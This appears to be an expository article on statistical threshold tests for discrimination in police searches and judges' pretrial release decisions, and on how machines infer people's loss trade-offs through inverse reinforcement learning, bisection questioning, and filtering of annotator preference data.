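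The model has more unknowns than the data alone can determine. For each race in each department, the data provide a search rate and a success rate, but the model has three unknowns, which are the threshold and the average and spread of the risk distribution. With four racial groups and 100 departments, there are 800 observed rates and 1,200 unknowns. The researchers assume that each risk distribution belongs to the beta family, a flexible set of curves between 0 and 1. They also build its average and spread from one component for the race and one for the department, which reduces the unknowns to 606. Finally, they assume that thresholds for the same race in different departments come from a common distribution, so the estimates for departments with few stops also use data from the others.

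They applied the test to 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014. The last column below shows their estimated thresholds converted into losses.

| Drivers | Searched | Successful searches | Estimated threshold (95% interval) | Missed contraband, compared with a fruitless search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% (14–16%) | 5.7 times as bad |
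| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% (3–10%) | 13 times as bad |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% (5–8%) | 16 times as bad |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% (11–16%) | 6.7 times as bad |

The success rates of searches for white and Black drivers differ by only three percentage points, but the estimated search threshold for white drivers is twice that for Black drivers. In 42 departments, search rates and success rates led to conflicting conclusions about discrimination against Black drivers. The threshold test found a lower threshold for Black drivers than for white drivers in nearly every department.

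Raleigh was one of the places where the simpler tests conflicted. Officers there searched 4% of Black drivers and 2% of white drivers, and found contraband in 16% and 13% of the searches. The outcome test therefore suggested discrimination against white drivers, while the threshold test estimated thresholds of 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers. Simoiu and colleagues suggest that Black drivers in Raleigh were more likely to have contraband in plain view. Searches made because the officer had seen suspected contraband were three times as common in stops of Black drivers as in stops of white drivers, and 52% of such searches found contraband. Almost any officer would search a car with drugs visible on the seat, so these searches raise the success rate without revealing anything about the threshold.

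### How much depends on the assumed distribution

Without the beta distributions, the statewide figures hardly restrict the thresholds. Every driver whom officers search has a risk at or above the threshold, so the threshold can't exceed the success rate. That gives upper limits of 32% for white drivers, 29% for Black drivers, 19% for Hispanic drivers and 26% for Asian drivers. The figures give no useful lower limit, because nobody knows how many unsearched drivers had contraband. A common threshold of 15% would fit all four groups if every searched driver had a risk of at least 15% and every other driver had a lower one.

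The narrow intervals in the table show how precisely the data determine the thresholds if the assumptions are right, but don't allow for the chance that the assumptions are wrong. Simoiu and colleagues found that their fitted model reproduced the search rates almost perfectly and the success rates quite well. But the invented situations with red and blue drivers fit the same rates perfectly and lead to opposite conclusions about discrimination.

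In the fitted model, lowering the search threshold for Black drivers by five percentage points in every department would more than triple their statewide search rate. The model therefore places many Black drivers just below the threshold. Searching these borderline drivers could have confirmed the estimate, but officers didn't search them.

The researchers also checked the assumption that thresholds don't vary from stop to stop. They generated artificial data in which thresholds varied randomly, with a standard deviation of up to five percentage points, and the estimated thresholds were still lower for Black and Hispanic drivers. Variation related to race would be a bigger problem for the test. If officers searched more readily at night and stopped more Black drivers then, Black drivers would face a lower average threshold even if officers ignored race.

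*Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) made the threshold test more than a hundred times faster to compute, and *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) applied the test to tens of millions of stops across the United States. More data of this kind will make the estimated search and success rates more precise, but can't show whether the beta distribution accurately describes the drivers whom officers let go without a search.

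*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) replaces the beta distribution with a weaker assumption, that the ratio between the two groups' densities always moves in one direction as risk rises. At least one of the two simple comparisons, of search rates or of success rates, must then be correct, so if both suggest discrimination against the same group, that conclusion is right. Situation 2 above violates the assumption. Blue drivers outnumber red ones at both very low and very high risks, so the ratio falls and then rises.

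This combined test found widespread discrimination against Black and Hispanic drivers in searches across 2.8 million stops by 56 agencies in California. In North Carolina's statewide figures, both comparisons also point to discrimination against these two groups, but they conflict for Asian drivers, so the combined test is inconclusive for that group. The test gives only the direction of any discrimination. Measuring how much worse officers consider a fruitless search of a white driver than of a minority driver still requires the thresholds.

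### Comparing loss parameters between groups

An observer who knows each case's risk could avoid the threshold test by estimating c separately for each group, as Laidlaw and Russell propose for insured and uninsured patients. They relate this to a criterion of fairness called group calibration or sufficiency. According to their Definition 5.1, a decision rule h satisfies the criterion if there are a score r(x) and a cutoff t for which

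- h(x) = 1 exactly when r(x) ≥ t
- Y is independent of the group A, given r(X)

The second condition means that among people with the same score, "yes" is the correct decision equally often in every group.

Lemma 5.2 states that a decision-maker who minimises expected loss satisfies this criterion if her loss parameter c_a is the same for every group a. This part is correct because the risk q(x) can serve as the score and c as the cutoff. Among patients with a 30% risk, 30% are having a heart attack, whatever their group.

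The lemma also states a converse. If c_a differs between two groups and some cases have risks between the two values, the rule supposedly fails the criterion. This is false as printed, because Definition 5.1 allows the score to include the decision itself. Consider

r(x) = q(x) + 2h(x)

Patients the doctor doesn't treat have scores from 0 to 1, and those she treats have scores from 2 to 3, so a cutoff of t = 2 reproduces her decisions. The score also determines the patient's risk. For example, a score of 2.3 means a risk of 30%. Once we know the score, knowing the patient's group doesn't help us predict whether they are having a heart attack. Every rule satisfies both conditions, including one that treats insured patients at a risk of 20% or more but uninsured patients only at 40% or more.

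Requiring the score to be q(x) itself would rule out this trick, but the converse would still need a stronger condition. Suppose the only insured patients with a risk between 20% and 40% are at 35%, and the only uninsured ones are at 25%. The doctor treats these insured patients and not the uninsured ones, as she would if she used a 30% threshold for everybody. Her decisions reveal different thresholds only if she treats somebody in one group but not somebody in the other whose risk is at least as high. The identified intervals for the two groups then have no value in common.

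The error in the lemma doesn't affect the proposal to estimate c for each group and compare the results. Laidlaw and Russell argue that their method's accuracy guarantees may make it more attractive than the threshold test. Those guarantees assume that the observer knows the risk in every case, but the North Carolina records contain only the search and what it found. An observer would first have to estimate the risks from these records, and the threshold test makes strong assumptions in order to do so.

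### Judges and the defendants they detain

Data on judges' pretrial release decisions have a similar gap, because an observer can see whether a defendant returns to court only if the judge releases the defendant. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) addresses it by calculating limits on the missing outcomes instead of assuming a shape for the distribution of risk.

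Comparing judges can narrow the limits on how many detained defendants would have failed to appear if released. Suppose a court assigns similar defendants to judges at random. A lenient judge releases 90 out of 100, and nine of them fail to appear. Anywhere from none to all ten of the detained defendants might also have failed to appear, so releasing everybody would have led to between 9 and 19 failures. A stricter judge releases 60 out of 100, and five of them fail to appear. Because her defendants are similar, between 4 and 14 of the 40 she detains would have failed to appear, which is 10% to 35%. Without the lenient judge's data, the upper limit would be 100%.

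The observer can now apply the reasoning about the heart-attack tests. Detention is the "yes" decision, and c is the loss from detaining somebody who would have appeared. If the strict judge follows a single threshold, everybody she detains has a risk of at least c, so c is at most 0.35. Suppose she also releases some defendants from a group with more previous offences, and 42% of them fail to appear. Everybody she releases has a risk of at most c, so c is at least 0.42. No value satisfies both limits, even if she learned things in court that the records omit. If only 20% of those released defendants had failed to appear, c would be between 0.20 and 0.35.

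In a 2022 draft of the study, Rambachan tested the 25 New York City judges who heard the most cases between 2008 and 2013. Each heard at least 5,000, and together they released about 74% of defendants. The city assigns judges to cases roughly at random within each courtroom and shift, and asks them to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear. An algorithm trained on defendants released by other judges divided each judge's cases into ten levels of predicted risk. Rambachan then checked whether any group of released defendants in the riskier half failed to appear at a higher rate than was possible for some group of detained defendants in the safer half.

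The result depends on which of a defendant's characteristics may change a judge's c. A judge might consider it worse to detain a young person than an older one, and would then reasonably use a higher threshold for the young. Rambachan therefore compared only defendants who were alike in the characteristics that might affect c. He repeated the test with different lists of characteristics and corrected the results for the number of judges tested.

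| Characteristics that may change c | Judges out of 25 who fail, before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| none | 12 | 6 |
| race | 12 | 6 |
| race and age | 12 | 5 |
| race and whether the charge is a felony | 14 | 8 |

Five of the 25 judges failed the test, which led to the study's main finding that at least 20% make systematic mistakes in predicting risk. The other judges may make mistakes too, since the test can miss them, particularly when the limits on detained defendants' risk are wide. Racial prejudice alone can't explain the results for most of the judges who failed, because they still failed when the test allowed c to depend on race. Their beliefs appeared to vary too little with the defendants' characteristics, so they treated the safest and the riskiest defendants as more alike than they were.

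If the observer lets every recorded characteristic change c, the test can almost never detect a mistake. A judge who releases a risky defendant and detains a safer one might have a different c for each. Rambachan proves that an observer needs both a restriction on what can change c and informative limits on the missing outcomes. With only one of these, any record is consistent with some combination of losses and private information.

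The restriction is easiest to defend where the law specifies what judges should consider. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on artificial intelligence and judicial decisions, notes that release decisions often involve considerations besides the risk of reoffending. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), a study of judges in Harris County, Texas, found cases that looked alike in the court data but ended differently because one alleged crime was more violent. In one case, the judge's notes described a man who had dragged and punched his wife. The researchers also found errors in the forms, crimes in other counties that were missing from the database, and details that came up only at the hearing.

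Rambachan's test allows for unrecorded details that change the judge's estimate of risk, but not for ones that change how bad she considers a mistake. The violence of an assault could change both, so a judge who failed the test might have been weighing harm to a victim, which the outcome "failed to appear" doesn't measure. In an additional analysis, Rambachan also counted new arrests as failures and found similar results.

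Rambachan also estimated what would happen if an algorithm replaced the judges who failed the test. If it decided only the cases where they made systematic mistakes, among defendants with very low or very high predicted risk, the results would be at least as good as before and up to 20% better. These figures use the least favourable assumptions about the missing outcomes. If it decided every case, the results could be up to 25% worse. Whether full replacement helped depended on the weight given to missed court dates relative to detention. An observer doesn't need to know a judge's c to correct her when she releases risky defendants and detains safer ones, but does need a loss function to say where the threshold should be.

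## Consequences for machines that learn preferences

Some machines learn what people want by observing their decisions, and then make similar decisions for them. Suppose a hospital trains a program on decisions a doctor made while the hospital had a perfect test for heart attacks. Every case is clear, so the record fits any c. The designers set c to 0.5, although the doctor's c is 0.1. The program will agree with the doctor about every patient from that time, including any the designers held back to check it.

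Then the hospital loses the test, and its patients' risks are now spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If the program treats from a risk of t upwards, each patient below t has an expected loss of q(1 − c) and each patient above t has an expected loss of (1 − q)c. The average loss per patient is

L(t) = ∫₀ᵗ q(1 − c) dq + ∫ₜ¹ (1 − q)c dq = (1 − c)t²/2 + c(1 − t)²/2

With c = 0.1, the best threshold is 0.1, which gives 0.0045 + 0.0405 = 0.045. The program's threshold of 0.5 gives 0.1125 + 0.0125 = 0.125. Among 1,000 patients, the two thresholds would produce these mistakes.

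| Threshold | Missed heart attacks | Needless treatments | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the doctor) | 5 | 405 | 0.045 |
| 0.5 (the program) | 125 | 125 | 0.125 |

The program's average loss is nearly three times the doctor's when both are measured by her loss function. A check that only counted mistakes would still favour the program, because it makes 250 mistakes and she makes 410.

As with the nearly optimal doctors earlier, the extra loss from a wrong threshold is (t − c)²/2, or 0.08 here. A designer who knows nothing about c can keep the extra loss to at most 0.125 by setting t to 0.5. If the identified interval has width w, choosing its midpoint limits the extra loss to w²/8. After the eight decisions that put c between 0.08 and 0.11, that limit is about 0.0001.

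The program could also avoid guessing by deciding only when every c in the interval leads to the same decision, and referring the other patients to the doctor. If it had learned only from clear cases, it would have to refer every uncertain patient. After those eight decisions, it would refer only the 3% whose risks lie between 8% and 11%, and the doctor's answers would narrow the interval further.

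### Rewards inferred from behaviour over time

In reinforcement learning, a machine receives a reward after each action and looks for the behaviour with the highest total reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes somebody's behaviour and looks for the reward function that would explain it. The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which each action earns a reward and affects which state comes next. If the person can't see the state and has to act on a belief about it, the process is partially observable.

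In their Appendix B, Laidlaw and Russell write the doctor's problem as a partially observable process with two states and two actions. The reward is the negative of the loss. Each new patient's state is drawn at random, regardless of the doctor's earlier actions, so she never has to plan ahead.

Her belief is the risk q, and maximising the expected reward leads to the usual threshold rule. Each decision therefore gives the observer one inequality:

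- if she treats at q, then c ≤ q
- if she withholds at q, then c ≥ q

When the doctor's beliefs take every value from 0 to 1, the observer can bound c arbitrarily closely from both sides. But if the doctor is always certain, q is always 0 or 1. Withholding at q = 0 implies c ≥ 0 and treating at q = 1 implies c ≤ 1, both of which the observer already knew.

Larger problems have a reward for every combination of state and action, which leaves far more to infer. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every action is then equally good. The doctor's problem avoids this only because the basic model assumes that mistakes are worse than correct decisions.

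Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward changes no decision, just as multiplying all the doctor's losses by ten changes none of hers. Other reward functions lead to the same decisions in the situations the observer has seen but different decisions elsewhere, as c = 0.1 and c = 0.5 did when the hospital lost its test.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah et al., 2018) illustrates the harmful kind with a program that buys flights. Its designer, Alice, would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She first tells the program to minimise the price, and it picks a $6 flight with a layover. She adds a penalty for layovers, the program picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she thinks her work is done. But she has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, because none of the program's mistakes drew her attention to them. Given a new set of flights,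 the program buys a cheap overnight one.

### From one decision to a sequence

Hidden information can make preferences easier to learn. In the doctor's problem, her decisions may reveal c exactly when she can't see the state, but they reveal nothing about it when she can. According to Laidlaw and Russell, earlier researchers who applied inverse reinforcement learning to partially observable problems considered the combination very difficult, because the inference was already ambiguous and the planning was hard to compute.

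A single counterexample doesn't show that hidden information usually helps. Laidlaw and Russell believe their insights should apply to sequences of decisions, but they prove nothing about sequences and leave them to future work. In a sequence, an action can affect later states or produce information, so a person may choose it for an effect several steps later.

Suppose the doctor can keep a patient for an hour and then use a perfect test. The delay has a loss of w, whether or not the patient is having a heart attack. Keeping the patient is best when w is below both q(1 − c) and (1 − q)c, which means that

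w/(1 − c) < q < 1 − w/c

With c = 0.1 and w = 0.045, she sends patients home if their risk is below 5%, treats them immediately if it is above 55%, and tests everyone in between. An observer who counted testing as not treating would conclude that c is 0.55, and that she considers a missed heart attack slightly less bad than a needless treatment.

An observer who left out the tested patients would avoid this mistake, but would learn only that c is between 0.05 and 0.55. What the doctor does after a test doesn't help, because every tested patient has become a clear case. The decision to test does help. If the lower switching point is a and the upper one is b, the two limits above give

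c = a / (1 − b + a) = 0.05 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.1

The observer can recover both c and w exactly, even though the doctor never makes a final decision about a patient whose risk is between 5% and 55%. This works only if the observer knows what the test can do and that the doctor took it into account. An observer studying a real sequence of decisions would have to model every option like this test.

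Choices with known outcomes can also reveal preferences. Alice knows what each flight costs and when it leaves. If she chooses an $8 daytime flight over an otherwise similar $6 overnight one, she shows that she would pay at least $2 to avoid flying overnight. People with different preferences would choose differently, because neither flight is better in every respect. In the doctor's clear cases, however, one option is guaranteed to have no loss under the basic model. Laidlaw and Russell's impossibility result depends on that guarantee as well as on certainty, so it doesn't apply to every choice with a known outcome.

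### Preferences or irrationality

Inverse reinforcement learning also needs an assumption about how well people pursue their goals. For example, three explanations could account for a doctor who treats exactly the patients whose risk is at least 10%.

- She considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as a needless treatment, and chooses the option with the lowest expected loss.
- She enjoys mistakes, and enjoys a missed heart attack nine times as much as a needless treatment, but always chooses the option she expects to enjoy least.
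- She has no preferences about patients and follows a rule that says to treat at 10%.

All three explanations predict every decision correctly. A machine that tried to give her what she wants would help her patients under the first and harm them under the second. Under the third, it would have nothing to aim for.

Armstrong and Mindermann, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), argue that a machine can't infer preferences just by choosing the simplest explanation of the decisions. In the doctor's case, the second explanation only reverses two parts of the first, and the third is shorter than either, so the simplest explanation might not be the right one. We reject the second because we already believe that doctors don't enjoy their patients' deaths, which the record doesn't show.

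Laidlaw and Russell's results for doctors who ignore evidence are consistent with this argument. They assume that mistakes are worse than correct decisions and that the doctor picks the best rule from one of several sets the observer has listed. Given these assumptions, cases with more uncertainty make the inference more precise, but they can't replace the assumptions.

### Asking instead of watching

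An observer who can choose the cases can find c much faster. Suppose a program asks the doctor with c = 0.1 about one patient at a time, always at the midpoint of the identified interval.

| Question | Patient's risk | Answer | Interval for c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | treat | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 25% | treat | 0 to 0.25 |
| 3 | 12.5% | treat | 0 to 0.125 |
| 4 | 6.25% | withhold | 0.0625 to 0.125 |

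This method is called bisection. The midpoint of the last interval is about 0.094, which is at most 0.031 from c. Four error-free answers are therefore enough for a precision of 0.05, while three would leave a possible error of 0.0625. The passive observer needed 74 decisions to reach the same precision with 95% confidence when p_c was 1. The difference grows as the required precision increases.

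| Precision | Questions with bisection | Passive decisions that suffice, p_c = 1 | Passive decisions that suffice, p_c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 | 74 | 7,378 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 369 | 36,889 |
| 0.001 | 9 | 3,689 | 368,888 |

Bisection doesn't depend on p_c, because the program chooses which cases to ask about and doesn't have to wait for borderline patients. But it needs a case at the right risk. In a hospital with only clear cases, the program would have to make one up, and the doctor might decide differently about a described patient than about a real one. Laidlaw and Russell give this description–experience gap as one reason to prefer observation. Another is that in many settings nobody can question the decision-maker.

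*Cooperative Inverse Decision Theory for Uncertain Preferences* (Robertson, Zhang and Koyejo, 2023) describes questioning as a game between an expert and a machine. In each round, the machine chooses a case and the expert classifies it. After a number of rounds, the machine names a threshold. Only the expert knows the expert's own threshold, but both players receive the same payoff, which is minus the distance between that threshold and the one the machine names.

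Robertson and colleagues prove that if every threshold is equally likely at the start, it is optimal for the expert to answer truthfully and the machine to bisect, which halves the possible error with each answer. On a scale where the current interval runs from 0 to 1, the expert's threshold is below t with probability t. Asking about a case at t therefore leaves an interval of length t with probability t, and one of length 1 − t otherwise. The expected length is t² + (1 − t)², which is smallest at the midpoint, where it is 0.5, compared with 0.82 at t = 0.9.

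### Experts who make errors

One wrong answer can ruin ordinary bisection. If the doctor mistakenly says "withhold" at 50%, the program will spend all its later questions on thresholds above 0.5. Robertson and colleagues use a version called probabilistic bisection, which never rules a threshold out completely. The machine keeps a probability distribution for c and asks about a case at its median. If answers are right with probability α, it multiplies the density on the side the answer points to by 2α and the density on the other side by 2(1 − α). (The printed algorithm has the two sides the wrong way round.)

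With α = 0.9, if the first answer is "treat" for a patient at 50% risk, the probability that c is below 0.5 rises from 50% to 90%. The median moves to 0.28, so the next question is about a patient at 28% risk instead of 25%. If answers are equally reliable at every risk, the error still shrinks geometrically, but more slowly than with perfect answers.

Their method covers any expert who becomes more likely to say "yes" as the risk rises. They prove that such an expert behaves like someone who draws a new threshold at random for each case. For example, a doctor whose threshold is 0.1, but who gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, behaves as if her threshold were 0.1 in 80% of cases, 0 in 10% and 1 in the other 10%. We can describe a panel of doctors who take turns in the same way, by the spread of their individual thresholds. The machine then looks for the median threshold, which is the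 risk at which the answer is "yes" half the time.

That median isn't always what the expert wants the machine to learn. A doctor who neglects some evidence might answer "treat" half the time at a risk of 15%, even though on reflection she would set the threshold at 10%. In the game, she could correct for this by deliberately answering "treat" more often between 10% and 15%. In the general case, Robertson and colleagues assume that experts can steer the machine this way, which would be hard for a doctor who doesn't know what she is neglecting.

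Much of the speed is lost if errors become more common near the threshold, as they do in the logistic model. For the doctor with c = 0.1 and β = 40, the table shows roughly how many answers are needed for the expected majority to be two standard errors from an even split.

| Distance of the case from c | Chance that her answer points the right way | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 88% | 7 |
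| 0.01 | 60% | 100 |
| 0.001 | 51% | 10,000 |

When an expert's answers become unreliable near the threshold, Robertson and colleagues repeat each question with similar cases until a statistical test shows which answer is in the majority. The error they guarantee for such experts shrinks slightly more slowly than one over the square root of the number of answers, so halving it takes more than four times as many answers. The exponential improvement in their abstract therefore applies to experts whose answers stay reliable up to the threshold. For other experts, the machine can still reach a rough estimate quickly.

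They tested the method only on simulated experts, including some that classified tumours from a data set of 569 breast cancer cases using a random selection of the 30 recorded features. After 15 questions, the average error was about 0.05 to 0.06, compared with 0.17 to 0.19 for passive observation. After 30, the passive errors had hardly changed. One possible explanation, which the experiment didn't test, is that most of the tumours are clearly benign or clearly malignant, so extra random cases add little. The "true" thresholds were also passive estimates, made from the whole training set, so the errors show how closely the results matched those estimates, not known thresholds.

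### Comparing whole decision rules

Metric elicitation asks people to compare the overall results of two decision rules. The doctor might see the two rows of the table at the start of this section, one with 5 missed heart attacks and 405 needless treatments, and the other with 125 of each. The first rule has the lower total loss when

5(1 − c) + 405c < 125(1 − c) + 125c

which simplifies to c < 0.3. If she prefers the first rule, she considers a missed heart attack more than 2.3 times as bad as a needless treatment. Further comparisons can narrow the range.

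Asking people to compare rules by their tables of errors works even in a hospital with a perfect test, because the rules can be hypothetical and make mistakes that no doctor there would make. The comparison presents the trade-off between the two kinds of mistake directly, so no patient's diagnosis needs to be uncertain. But a doctor who decides about patients every day may never have compared tables of errors. Robertson and colleagues argue that people find it easier to classify examples, and that their own method therefore avoids the description–experience gap. They tested no people, so their experiments don't show which method comes closer to the trade-offs doctors make at work.

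### Whether to ask easy questions

Bisection leads the machine to ask about the cases a person finds hardest. Two earlier papers seem to advise the opposite. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) considers a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. If every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the best, a robot that halves the possibilities will ask its owner to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. The owner can't tell the two apart, so the answer is close to random.

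Their remedy is to choose the question with the greatest expected information gain:

information gain = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's average uncertainty about the answer

Uncertainty here means entropy, which is 1 bit when two answers are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. If every possible owner is equally likely to give either answer, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If half of the possible owners would certainly give one answer and the other half would certainly give the other, the gain is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Mindermann and colleagues use the same measure to choose questions for Alice.

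A clear case has a gain of 0 − 0 = 0 when people make no errors, because the robot can already predict their answer. An easy question in this sense must be easy for the person to answer, but unlike a clear case, it must also get different answers from people with different preferences.

Bıyık and colleagues tested their method with 15 people in simulated driving and throwing tasks and 12 people with a real robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions chosen by information gain and 15 chosen by an older method designed to eliminate as many possible reward functions as it can. The older method has a serious flaw because it gives a perfect score to a question whose two options are identical. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all the tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the machine had learned from those questions. These results show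 an advantage over a flawed method in small groups. Mindermann and colleagues compared their method with random questions and used only simulated answers.

Laidlaw and Russell reply that the decisions closest to a person's threshold are probably the hardest, but that an observer must see such decisions to recover the threshold exactly. They describe a trade-off between how easy a decision is for the person and how much it helps the observer. The formula for information gain shows when this trade-off begins to matter. Suppose the machine has narrowed c to two equally likely values and asks the logistic doctor with β = 40 about a patient halfway between them.

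| Possible values of c | Patient's risk | Chance that her answer matches her c | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 50% | over 99.9% | 1.00 bit |
| 0.1 or 0.2 | 15% | 88% | 0.47 bits |
| 0.10 or 0.12 | 11% | 60% | 0.03 bits |

At first the best question is easy, because 50% is far from both values. Later, no easy question can separate the remaining values. Deciding about a patient at 50% would be easy for her, but she would treat that patient whether her c was 0.10 or 0.12. Asking easy questions therefore works at the beginning of the process, and Laidlaw and Russell's point applies once the machine needs precision.

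The machine can also stop asking questions before they become too hard. Bıyık and colleagues assign each question a penalty, such as the time it takes to answer, and prove that the machine should stop when no remaining question is worth its penalty. In the hospital with evenly spread risks, using 0.11 instead of 0.10 would add only 0.00005 to the average loss, so asking a doctor hundreds of questions to separate those two values is unlikely to be worthwhile.

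### Discarding ambiguous examples

Developers who train language models on people's comparisons face a similar choice when annotators disagree about which of two responses is better. Removing the disputed pairs makes the data look cleaner, but if people answered without error, it could also remove the only cases that reveal their trade-offs. Suppose a medical data set leaves out all patients with a risk between 5% and 20% because doctors disagree about them. The remaining decisions of a doctor with c = 0.1 show only that she considers a missed heart attack between 4 and 19 times as bad as a needless treatment.

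When people do make random errors, filtering also changes the apparent strength of their preferences. Suppose three annotators judge each pair independently, following the Bradley–Terry model, and the developer keeps only the pairs on which all three agree. If each annotator has a 73% chance of choosing A, all three choose A 39% of the time and all three choose B 2% of the time. A therefore wins 95% of the pairs that remain. Filtering cubes the odds, so the estimated score gap is 3.0 instead of 1.0.

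If every pair has three annotators, keeping only the unanimous pairs triples all the inferred gaps in value between options. The relative sizes of the gaps stay the same, but a model trained on the filtered data will be much too confident about what people prefer. If some pairs have two annotators and others have five, the relative sizes change too. The filter also keeps 97% of the pairs that people judge the same way 99% of the time, but only a quarter of the evenly balanced pairs, which provide about 25 times as much information per answer.

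There is a good case for discarding answers from people who had no opinion or weren't paying attention, as Ghafouri and colleagues may have found with some annotators. But disagreement alone can't identify such people, because careful people also split evenly over two equally good responses, and so do two groups with strong and opposite preferences.

Letting people give a third answer helps with some of this. Bıyık and colleagues let their simulated users reply "about equal" and treated the reply as evidence about the size of the score gap between two options. In their model, users give this reply 46% of the time when the options are equally good, and 10% of the time when the gap is 3. The simulated users made fewer wrong choices, and the robot learned faster. If the doctor replied "about equal" at a risk of 10%, that would directly indicate that her c is close to 0.1. A developer who deleted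 the reply as ambiguous would lose one of the most informative answers the doctor could give.
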